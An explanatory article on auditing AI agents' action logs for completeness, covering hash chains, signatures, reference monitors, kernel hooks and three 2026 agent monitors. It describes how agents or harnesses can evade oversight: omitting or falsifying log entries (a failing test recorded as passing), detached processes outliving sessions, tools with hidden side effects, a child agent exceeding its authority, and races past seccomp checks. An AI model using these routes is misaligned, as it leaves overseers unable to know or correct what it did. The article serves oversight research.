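# Logging AI agents at tool gateways and network proxies: can the record be shown to be complete?

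## What does it mean for an agent's log to be complete?

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that acts on its output. It can run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages with little or no human involvement. People find out what an agent did by reading its log, a file with an entry for each action. The harness, the program that runs the agent, usually writes the log. If the harness leaves out an action because of a bug, a design choice or tampering, the log is one entry shorter but otherwise looks the same.

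An obvious remedy is to keep a second record at a point that an action must pass before it takes effect. That point could be, for example, a tool gateway (a server that sits between agents and their tools and forwards each call), an egress proxy (a server that all outgoing network traffic must go through) or the operating system. Whether this record can establish that no action went unrecorded depends partly on engineering and partly on what "no action" means.

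### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to analyse a spreadsheet, and the agent needs a Python library that the machine lacks. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model answers with a structured request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which the request has an identifier, a tool name (here, a shell) and an input (here, `pip install pandas`). The command has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, and other software has to carry it out.

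The harness reads the request and starts the command. The shell launches Python, which contacts a package index over the network, downloads several archives and unpacks hundreds of files to disk. When the command ends, the harness copies its text output into a result block, attaches the original identifier and sends the block to the model, which either makes another request or finishes.

At least six parties could write something down along this path.

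| Point on the path | Who writes the record | What an entry can hold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | The model's provider | The request, word for word | Whether anything ran; its copy of the result is the harness's version |
| Harness | The agent's own software | The request, the harness's handling of it, the output | Whatever the harness drops, and most of what went on inside the command |
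| Tool gateway | The gateway's operator | Each call to a tool behind the gateway, and the reply | Tools that the harness runs directly, as it may well do with a shell |
| Operating system | The machine's administrator | Processes, file changes, connections | Which agent or tool call was responsible |
| Egress proxy | The network's operator | Destination, time and volume of traffic | Anything that stays on the machine |
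| Receiving service | The package index, mail server or database | The request as it arrived, and its effect there | Everything the agent did elsewhere |

An identity system, which issues the permissions an agent acts under, could be a seventh. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists identity, network, endpoint and data as the four layers of infrastructure that an agent's action touches. The identity system's entries would show that the agent had permission to act, but not that it acted.

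Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a couple of other tools on its own servers, where a single request from the harness can trigger several searches. For these calls, the customer's operating system and proxy can record only the connection to Anthropic, and the harness can copy only what the response contains.

Of these records, normally only the harness's log exists. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. A language model read the code and quoted file and line for each verdict, and a second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The human spot check happened not to cover this property, so the audit may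 have misjudged a framework or two, but the overall pattern seems reliable. Hardly any deployed agent comes with an independent record, meaning one whose writer neither the agent nor its harness can control.

### Terms and two metrics

A log is complete if every action of a stated kind, in a stated period, has an entry. The converse property, occurrence, means that every entry records an action that really happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows both properties from an international standard on financial auditing.

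Completeness is different from integrity, which means that nobody has changed the log's entries since they were written. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains (each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it) and digital signatures. The last three protect only entries that were written, so a log can have the highest grade and still lack an action that nobody recorded.

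Nian and colleagues also put numbers on how much a log holds. They start from the "policy-relevant" actions, among them tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Each deployment has to specify its own set. Over that set they define two metrics:

- **Action Coverage Rate** = relevant actions for which the record preserves at least one field ÷ all relevant actions.
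- **Record Fidelity** = for each covered action, the share of the needed fields that the record preserves, averaged over all covered actions.

The needed fields are the smallest set from which a reader could reconstruct what the action did to the outside world. Coverage alone is a weak test, since an entry containing only a tool's name counts. In the paper's example, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but omits both the query and the data that came back. If every entry is like that, the coverage rate is 1, but fidelity is close to 0 and nobody can reconstruct any of the actions. A log can also miss most actions but describe the rest in full.

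When no relevant action took place, both metrics equal 1 by convention, because nothing is missing. An empty file can therefore get a perfect score, but a broken logger can produce the same empty file as an idle agent.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and its log for that day has 190 entries. Someone with perfect knowledge of what the agent did finds that 186 of the entries each match a different action. Coverage is 186 out of 200, or 93%, with 14 actions missing from the log. The other four entries are false, so about 98% of the entries are true.

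Comparing the totals would have suggested that only 10 actions were missing, because the four false entries offset four of the 14 omissions. With 14 false entries, the log would have had exactly 200 entries and the totals would have matched.

Suppose reconstructing an action takes four fields: the tool, its arguments, the time and the result. Of the 186 matched entries, 150 have all four and 36 have only the tool and the time. Record Fidelity is then (150 × 1 + 36 × 0.5) ÷ 186, or about 90%. Both metrics are at least 90%, but a reader can fully reconstruct only 150 of the 200 actions, or 75%.

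The four false entries affect neither score. The formal model of Nian and colleagues defines each entry as a partial observation of one or more real steps, so it cannot represent a fabricated entry. It also leaves open how to treat a field with a wrong value. Dai and colleagues test rewrites, such as a failing test recorded as passing, as well as omissions and fabrications. Checking a log for false entries therefore requires a further figure, like the 98% above, and some check on the values.

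Matching events to log entries is less tidy in practice than it is here, because a logging system may store the same event several times or fold several events into one line. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a system that joins agent logs to operating-system records and keeps two separate counts for this reason. Seventeen copies of one event count as one occurrence with seventeen pieces of evidence. Seventeen separate file openings can share one line in the system's graph, with a count of seventeen. Wong and Chen add that neither count is a claim that the system captured everything that occurred.

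In the example, a reader cannot calculate coverage from the log alone, because it contains 190 entries but does not show the true total of 200. An operator who reports 93% coverage must have obtained that total some other way, perhaps from a test in which the agent followed a known script, or from an independent record.

### Complete with respect to what?

A coverage figure means little until someone has fixed the kind of action, the boundary of the system and the period.

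The kind of action matters most, because counting tool calls is different from counting their effects. In the `pip install` example, a log with a single entry records every tool call but misses hundreds of file changes. Wong and Chen point out that a shell command in the agent's trace does not prove that the corresponding process ran. They also note that the trace need not show when a tool starts another process, touches an undeclared file or makes a network request through a library.

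In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built that runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It records when processes start or end and when they read, write or rename files. In a staged scenario, they used the monitor to reconstruct a causal chain that passed from one process to another through a file and was missing from the application's own trace. This shows that such gaps exist, but a single staged scenario doesn't establish how common they are.

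A list of tool names also gives little idea of how much a single call can do. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes a session in which a coding agent sorted its own tools into ten classes of effect, ranging from writing a file to contacting a person. The shell alone could produce effects in five of the ten classes. This evidence comes from one session and relies on the agent's own reading of its tool descriptions, but it is consistent with a shell's purpose, which is to run arbitrary commands.

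The operating system's record can miss things that an application's log captures. According to *AgentSight* (2025), application-level tools miss what happens outside the application's process, while system-level tools capture system calls but not the intent behind them. If an agent sends an email through a web service, a record of network connections may show an encrypted connection but not the email. Evidence that every tool call was logged therefore doesn't establish that every effect was logged, or vice versa.

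A log can also omit requests that never become actions. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. In one run that Dai and colleagues examined, the model sent three calls in a single reply. The harness refused the reply, asked for one call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or one other reason, the record was missing calls the model had made in 19 of the harness's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Since the refused calls never ran, such a record could still list every command that took effect. But it would not list everything the model tried to do, which is what matters to an investigator checking whether the model attempted something forbidden.

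The scope of a completeness claim can be just as unclear. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a firm's mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the agent's log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Coverage is three out of four if the claim is about all such emails from the account, but it could be three out of three if the claim is only about those the agent sent. These two records can't establish whether the agent sent the fourth.

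The period a log covers is hard to define because an agent's effects can outlast the session that caused them. An agent can start a background process or schedule a job that changes files an hour after the harness has closed its log. Cui and colleagues list child processes that detach from the session as one way a compromised agent could escape application-level monitoring. A log that omits those changes might still be a complete record of "the session", but it could not be a complete record of "everything the agent caused on Tuesday".

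### Why the definition matters

A claim has to state these choices before anyone can test it. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Every action is logged" specifies almost none of this. A testable version might be that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March has an entry in the agent's log. It would also specify that the log is checked against the mail gateway's delivery record, and that one delivery by the agent without a matching entry refutes the claim.

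The European Union's *Article 12*, the record-keeping provision of its AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. For remote biometric identification systems, the article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It leaves the contents open for other high-risk systems and, as Zhao observes, does not specify which records would settle a given claim. An operator could therefore have the required logging in place and still be unable to show that the log is complete.

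No operator has this duty yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The duty depends on what a system is for, so many agents will not be subject to it. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

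## Why can a tamper-evident log still be missing actions?

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, but it can still lack an action that the harness never recorded. Such logs usually rely on a hash chain, and many designs add digital signatures or checkpoints that an outsider keeps. A log with all three can pass every check despite the missing action, though operators often present such logs as proof of what an agent did.

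### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and a small change produces a completely different one. The method relies on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, sets out a typical chain for agent logs:

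1. The recorder writes the first entry and leaves its "previous hash" field empty.
2. Before writing the next entry, the recorder converts the previous one to a standard text form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and hashes it.
3. The recorder stores that hash in the new entry, and repeats the procedure for every entry after it.

To check the log, a reader recomputes each entry's hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

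Suppose a log has five entries, and each one after the first contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits the third entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the fourth. Correcting that copy changes the fourth entry's own hash, which then doesn't match the copy in the fifth. Deleting the third entry leaves the fourth with the hash of a missing entry, and swapping two entries also breaks links. According to *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), insertion is the subtlest case. A forged entry can contain the correct hash of the entry before it, but the genuine entry after it still contains the hash of the entry it originally followed.

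The last entry in a hash chain is less protected than the others because no later entry contains its hash. In the agent ledger that *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes, that entry contains the run's final verdict, so editing it could make a failed run look like a pass. Someone could also cut entries off the end because, as *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for biosecurity screening of agents, explains, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. And since hashing needs no secret, anyone who can write to the whole file can change an early entry and recompute all the later hashes.

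### Signatures and outside checkpoints

Signatures make that last attack harder. The writer signs each entry, including the previous entry's hash, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't produce valid signatures for a rewritten chain. But under Sharif's basic procedure the agent holds the private key, so it can sign a rewritten chain.

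*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses an intruder who captures the logging machine and its current key. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. Someone who breaks in after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but can't work backwards to the earlier keys. They can still delete old entries, but a trusted machine that knows the starting key will detect the deletion when it next checks the log. Nothing protects entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. In an email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey later wrote that such logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them.

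With an agent, the software writing the log may be unreliable from the first entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) starts from that assumption. Each time the logger adds an event, it has to publish a signed commitment, a short value that fixes the entire log so far. Auditors collect these commitments and demand proof that each later one extends the earlier ones. Without this check, the logger could fork its history by keeping two versions, each internally valid, and showing them to different people. Arranging the hashes in a tree cuts the proof that one event is in a log of 80 million from 800 MB, for a plain chain, to about 3 KB. But Crosby and Wallach point out that if whoever controls the logger knows that nobody will audit a commitment, they can tamper with the log undetected.

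A simpler checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept where the log's owner can't alter it. The permission server in *aiAuthZ* (2026) supplies its latest hash on request so that others can keep a copy, because an administrator could otherwise rewrite the whole log undetected. A checkpoint's strength depends on who keeps it. *Bounded Loops* ranks a hash in an operator's terminal as weak, one in an append-only build log as better, and one countersigned by a service beyond the agent's reach as better still.

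Checkpoints also leave a gap because they can't protect entries written after the latest one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) calculate that with one event per second and a checkpoint every 100 events, the gap lasts 100 seconds. They estimate that posting those checkpoints to a low-cost public blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

| What happened | Plain chain | Signed chain, key out of the attacker's reach | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
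|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, deletion, insertion or swap in the middle | Exposed, unless the attacker recomputes every later hash | Exposed | Exposed |
| Edit to the final entry | Can stay hidden | Exposed | Exposed, if the checkpoint covers it |
| Final entries cut off | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed, if the checkpoint covers them |
| Rewrite of the whole log | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed, up to the checkpoint |
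| Action never written | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

### What the tests caught

Three sets of tests from 2026 support most of this table. Nakrani ran 500 random trials each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, and the chain check flagged all 2,000. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) attacked ten-entry logs whose hashes depended on a secret key, using five methods with 100 trials each. The check detected every attempt. In the most elaborate method, the attacker forged the first entry's hash and copied it into the second entry so that the link still matched, but this failed because the attacker didn't have the key. Fernandez also made 1,800 attacks on signed records of human decisions, using altered fields, forged signatures, swapped identities and replays of old records, and the verifier caught all of them.

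Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a harder test that also attacked the end of the log. They chose ten positions in a 10,000-event log, eight spread through the interior and two at the end. The chain alone exposed all the reorderings but missed one of the ten edits and one of the ten deletions, both of the final event. Adding a hash tree over each batch of events exposed those two as well. Forks went undetected until the team compared them with outside checkpoints, which exposed all ten.

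The resulting 90% figure depends on which positions were edited. A random edit to a 10,000-event log would almost never change the last event, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Nakrani's 500 deletions probably did not include the final entry, since the check as described would pass a log that was missing only its final entries. Fernandez deleted only middle entries.

The mathematics predicts near-perfect scores, and Nakrani presents the trials as a check that the software works as designed. The trials are still useful evidence that an operator can have this protection with little delay. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds in Nakrani's system and 48 in the full version of Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

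But every attack in these tests targeted something software had already recorded. Nakrani assumes the recorder captures events honestly. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal and say the log alone can't reveal an event suppressed within a batch.

### Why a missing event breaks nothing

Suppose an agent reads a file, emails it to a stranger and then runs a test, but the harness logs only the file read and the test. The test's entry contains the hash of the file read's entry, which was the latest at the time. The chain is unbroken because the email never had an entry. The log can be identical to that of an agent that never sent the email. Its signatures are valid, and it matches an outside checkpoint because the outsider received a hash of the same two entries.

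When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in an experiment, its own hash chain verified on all 28. Sharif's draft warns that an agent that records itself could omit actions without anyone outside detecting it. The draft forbids gaps in the chain and requires a special entry after a crash to document any that occur, but the same software has to detect the gap and write the entry. Sequence numbers also don't reveal omissions if the harness assigns them only when it writes an entry. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes having independent recorders number the events on each channel so that omissions leave gaps.

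### Two worlds with the same records

Zhao turns this observation into a proof about claims that every action in scope met a stated policy. Each claim gets one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* when the records establish that an action in scope violated the policy. It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao applies the same verdicts to the claim that every external action is logged.

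The model rests on some strong assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. This party can omit actions from the log but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. Any approval they record from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

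A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid approval, and logs them. In a second case, it also sends *c* without approval and leaves *c* out of the log. The two logs are identical, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases on the claim that every email sent had valid approval. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

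The coverage corollary generalises this. If one more violation could always have occurred without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, no sound rule can ever return "supported". That verdict is wrong if the claim is already false. If the claim is true, one more violation, omitted by the audited party, would make it false but leave the auditor with the same records, so the rule would still return "supported". An auditor who has only the agent's own log is always in this position.

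Another corollary covers signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints. An omitted action changes none of the entries that the audited party submits, so it doesn't change the signatures on them or a checkpoint of them. This is true even if an outsider holds the checkpoint, because its content came from the audited party. The evidence is therefore the same whether or not an unlogged action happened, and the verdict still can't be "supported".

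The proof sets a demanding standard, because "supported" has to be correct in every world that fits the records, however unlikely. An auditor who has read a harness's code and tested it heavily might reasonably be fairly confident in its log, and the proof's model doesn't account for that confidence. But the confidence would come from the code review and the tests. The signatures would give the auditor no further reason to think the log is complete.

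The proof allows remedies other than a second record. Zhao requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, and calls an independent record one way to provide it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway in secure hardware that can prove which program is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had disabled the recorder. They leave this to future work and note that an agent might still act through channels outside the protected program.

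### One violation is enough to refute

One authenticated violation is enough to refute a claim that a policy was followed, whereas supporting the claim requires records that would have shown any violation. For example, suppose a policy requires an approval for each action, the records show an action, and a complete, independent log of approvals contains none that covers it. Zhao proves that "contradicted" is then the correct verdict in every scenario consistent with the records, even if other records are missing.

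Proving a violation from a log can depend on the assumption that the audited party never invents actions. If a harness could log a prohibited email that it never sent, its entry alone would not prove a violation. The impossibility results hold without this assumption, because allowing invented entries only adds to the possible histories that an auditor can't tell apart.

The corollaries also state conditions that are necessary but may not be sufficient. An auditor with an independent gateway log has met one of them, but if the agent can send email by another route, the violation may still be missing from that log. Zhao gives a gateway that no action can bypass as an example of what else would be needed.

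### The March emails

Zhao applies the verdicts to the teaching case with the extra email at the mail gateway. The case uses invented records and no real agent. In it, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to the checkable claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant, which is a permission that a signed-in person approves before the email is sent. The grant specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes one log, an authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The case has five states of evidence.

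In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step, but it doesn't show what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true.

State B adds records for one email, tx-19. The agent's log includes a grant, and the authorization server's record shows that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email complied with the policy, but supporting the claim would require the same match for every other delivery in March.

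State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in the chat interface, but the log doesn't identify a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery. If the authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period, the absence of a grant there contradicts the whole March claim. The confirmation doesn't count because the agent's own interface wrote it, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. The user may still have intended to send the email. This refutation relies on the no-invention assumption because only the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. The gateway identifies only the account, which people can also use.

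In State D, the agent's log again lists no grant for tx-31, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In State E, the agent's log has a valid hash chain and valid signatures, but it records three emails while the gateway's log records four. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth. No outsider holds a checkpoint of the agent's log, so someone may have rewritten the log and signed it again. A checkpoint could have exposed a rewrite, but it couldn't have shown who sent the fourth email. Whether that email belongs in the agent's log is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. Zhao recommends that the gateway log which client program sent each message.

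## What must be true of a recorder for no action to get past it?

An independent recorder can support a claim of completeness only if every action in scope must pass through it. Since 1972, computer security has had a standard list of conditions for a component that nothing can bypass. The list comes from access control, where an unchecked access could leak a secret, instead of just leaving a gap in a log.

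### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's plan for defending such a machine against a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach other people's data. The plan centred on a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement it:

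- It must be tamper-proof, because its checks are worthless if a program can alter them.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the checks suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and runs every time.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,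 too many to analyse completely.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the "always invoked" requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

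They also explained why gaps are hard to find. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Normal use doesn't expose an unwanted access path, because normal users don't try it. Someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if the mechanism is small and simple. A recorder needs the same inspection, because its log doesn't show the actions it missed.

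A recorder is easier to get right than a reference monitor in one respect, because it doesn't have to judge correctly which actions to allow. If a monitor wrongly allows a harmful action but logs it, the record is still complete.

### Why audit went inside the trusted computing base

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes the audit schemes of its time as mostly serving accounting and too inflexible for detecting break-ins or assessing damage. The panel wanted systems that could record each "direct and induced transaction" on behalf of a chosen user, which today would be like recording both an agent's shell command and the file changes it sets off. The panel considered how to protect this recording function and stop anyone from bypassing it a critical issue.

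The US Department of Defense (1985) turned such ideas into a standard for evaluating computers, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC). It graded systems from class D (minimal protection) to class A1. Most of its requirements applied to the trusted computing base, meaning all the parts of a system whose failure would break its security guarantees. From class C2 upwards, the trusted computing base itself had to create the audit trail and protect it from modification, destruction and unauthorized access.

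It makes sense to put the recorder in the component that checks accesses, because that component already has the facts an entry needs and is already protected from users. If the recorder were an ordinary program, it would learn of an access only when another program reported it, and a user who took control of the recorder could switch it off. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* accordingly put the event recorder inside the trusted computing base, along with the controls that turn the recording of particular events on and off.

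At class C2, the system had to be able to record:

- logins and other uses of identification and authentication
- the introduction of an object into a user's address space, such as opening a file or starting a program
- the deletion of objects
- actions by operators, administrators and security officers.

Each entry had to give the time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. For file events it also had to name the file. Higher classes added further details, such as the file's security level.

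A compliant audit trail could still be far from complete. The standard required an entry when a program opened a file, but not for each read or write that followed. Administrators could choose to audit only certain users. Auditing was required from class C2, but the trusted computing base didn't have to meet Anderson's three requirements until B3, three classes higher. A C2 system could therefore pass evaluation without anyone showing that every access went through the code that wrote the trail.

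### Testing the claim in Linux

Linux has a framework for this kind of check, Linux Security Modules, which Wright, Cowan and colleagues described in 2002. It adds hooks to the kernel, which are calls to a security module at the points where the kernel is about to use a sensitive object. When a program opens a file, roughly the following happens:

1. The kernel copies the file's path out of the program's memory.
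2. It finds the file that the path refers to and applies the ordinary permission rules.
3. It calls the hook, and the security module approves or refuses access to that particular file.
4. If the module approves, the kernel opens the file.

The hook's position deep inside the kernel matters because a monitor at the kernel's entrance could check only the path, and another thread of the program could change that path after the monitor checked it but before the kernel used it.

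Because hooks are spread over a large kernel, developers can forget or misplace one. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, turned the search for such mistakes into a type-checking problem. They labelled sensitive objects "unchecked", let a hook change the label to "checked", and required the "checked" label wherever the kernel performed a sensitive operation. An analysis tool then reported any path on which an unchecked object could reach such an operation.

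One path past the hook involved file locking. The hook approved a file, but the kernel then looked the file up again by its number. In between, a second thread could make that number refer to a different file, and the kernel would lock a file that no hook had checked. In a log built on the same hook, the entry would name the wrong file.

The same researchers also built a tool that compared hook calls with sensitive operations on a running kernel. It can test only the code that the chosen workload runs. The static method covers code that never runs in a test, but both methods depend on a correct definition of "sensitive operation".

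Researchers were still finding mistakes many years later. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) searched version 4.18.5 of the kernel for missing, inconsistent and redundant permission checks and reported 36 new errors, of which kernel developers confirmed 14. The search covered ordinary permissions as well as security hooks, so these weren't all gaps in hook coverage, but they show how hard it is to keep checks complete as a kernel changes.

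Bates, Tian and colleagues (2015) used this structure for recording in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*. Their Linux Provenance Modules track which processes read and wrote which data across the whole system. The recording hooks sit alongside the authorization hooks, so the system records an access once the security module has approved it. The overhead in normal operation was as little as 2.7%.

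Their case for completeness relies on the earlier research. If the authorization hooks cover every sensitive operation, the recording hooks do too. This is a better argument than exists for most loggers, but any operation the authorization hooks miss will also be missing from the record. Mediation also only ensures that an event reaches the recorder, which may still lose it under heavy load.

### Three places for an agent's recorder

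Three systems from 2026 apply these ideas to agents at different boundaries. They are mainly meant to control what agents do, but each also produces a record. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) puts a permission gate at tool dispatch, where the harness passes the model's request to a tool. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel) and sends network traffic through a proxy. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and monitors what enters and leaves it.

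| | Metis | AgentBouncer | KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Tool dispatch | System calls, plus a network proxy | Edge of a virtual machine |
| What counts as an event | A named tool call with its arguments | An operation on a file, program, process or web address | A file operation, a network request or an exchange with the user |
| What produces no event | Anything a tool does beyond its declared call | System calls outside the intercepted groups | Temporary files and other activity that stays inside the machine |
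| What the designers trust | The gate, the dispatcher, the tools' descriptions of themselves and the host | The kernel, installed system tools, the harness and the model provider | The host, the isolation layer and the monitor; also that the model provider doesn't collude with an attacker |

### Is the recorder always invoked?

Metis sends built-in tools, plug-ins and tools from external servers through one registry and one gate. Yu checked the gate's decisions in ten cases across five ways of invoking a tool, and all ten matched the expected result. In another test, the gate and a filtered tool list blocked a child agent's attempt to exceed its authority and hid all five tools that the child could have used to escape. When Yu removed both protections, the attempt succeeded and the tools reappeared.

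These tests support the claim that declared tool calls reach the gate. They do not cover what a tool does after the gate admits it, and Yu says that Metis does not establish the absence of hidden side effects.

Joos and Pradel gave an agent a tool called `validate_patch`, which checked a code change as advertised but also deleted a system file containing group passwords. A log at tool dispatch would have an accurate entry for the validation but none for the deletion. They ran 85 attacks using malicious tools. LlamaGuard-Prompt and Drift, two defences that relied on prompts or tool calls, stopped none, while AgentBouncer stopped all but six.

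Intercepting system calls doesn't guarantee complete mediation, because somebody still has to choose which calls to intercept. AgentSentinel, a rival monitor in the same experiments, produced no event when a program killed an unrelated process, and 16 of the 20 attacks of this kind succeeded. AgentBouncer does intercept process management, along with file access, program execution and networking.

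One test of AgentBouncer gives indirect evidence about its coverage. AgentBouncer normally uses a language model to judge any request not settled by a fixed list of 60 allowed patterns or by earlier decisions. Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything not on the list. None of their 340 attacks then succeeded, so none could have run entirely through calls that the system failed to intercept. But refusing one necessary step is enough to stop an attack, so the result doesn't show that AgentBouncer intercepted every step, which a complete record would require.

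This boundary also has a timing problem. AgentBouncer uses seccomp, a Linux feature that can pause a system call and hand it to a supervising program. The Linux manual warns that if the supervisor reads a path from the monitored program's memory and then lets the call continue, another thread can change the path before the kernel reads it. The log may then name a file that the program never opened. Kernel hooks avoid this race because of where they run, but a recorder based on seccomp needs its own protection, such as opening the file itself and passing the open file to the program.

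Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about remembered checks also proved justified. In one run, AgentBouncer's judge allowed a harmless read of processor information and extended the permission to the entire `/sys` directory. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without the judge reviewing it. Remembered decisions like this accounted for two of the 36 attacks that succeeded against the full system. They don't have to harm the record if the system logs remembered decisions as well as new ones.

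Hempel and colleagues make the strongest claim of the three, that their boundary gives a complete record of the agent's effects. They base this claim on the design of the virtual machine, which has a shared working directory, a network connection that leads to a proxy, and a terminal, all of which the monitor covers. They state that the claim assumes there are no other channels to the outside.

The attack experiments on KAIROS don't test that assumption. The benchmarks simulate tools in memory, so there was no real boundary to cross, and an adapter converted each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. On the AgentDojo benchmark, KAIROS cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, which is evidence of how well it decides which effects to allow, but not of whether an effect could get past the boundary. The delay tests did use the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to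 each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

There is a reasoned argument that each system mediates every action, and some tests support the arguments for Metis and AgentBouncer. No one has searched any of these systems for unmediated paths in a way comparable to the work on Linux hooks.

### More events, less meaning

A lower boundary captures more but produces a log that is harder to read. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per run. Joos and Pradel limited each run to 40 rounds of model output and tool use, so AgentBouncer averaged at least 700 decisions per round. It settled almost 97% of them with the fixed list, and many of the requests settled this way are routine reads of system files that any command needs.

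Individual entries also contain less detail, particularly for encrypted connections. AgentBouncer's proxy decrypts web traffic to recover the full address and content, but for other kinds of connection it may get only the destination. File entries can also lack detail. Five of 20 attempts to plant code in a shell start-up file succeeded because the judge had the file's name but not the text being written to it.

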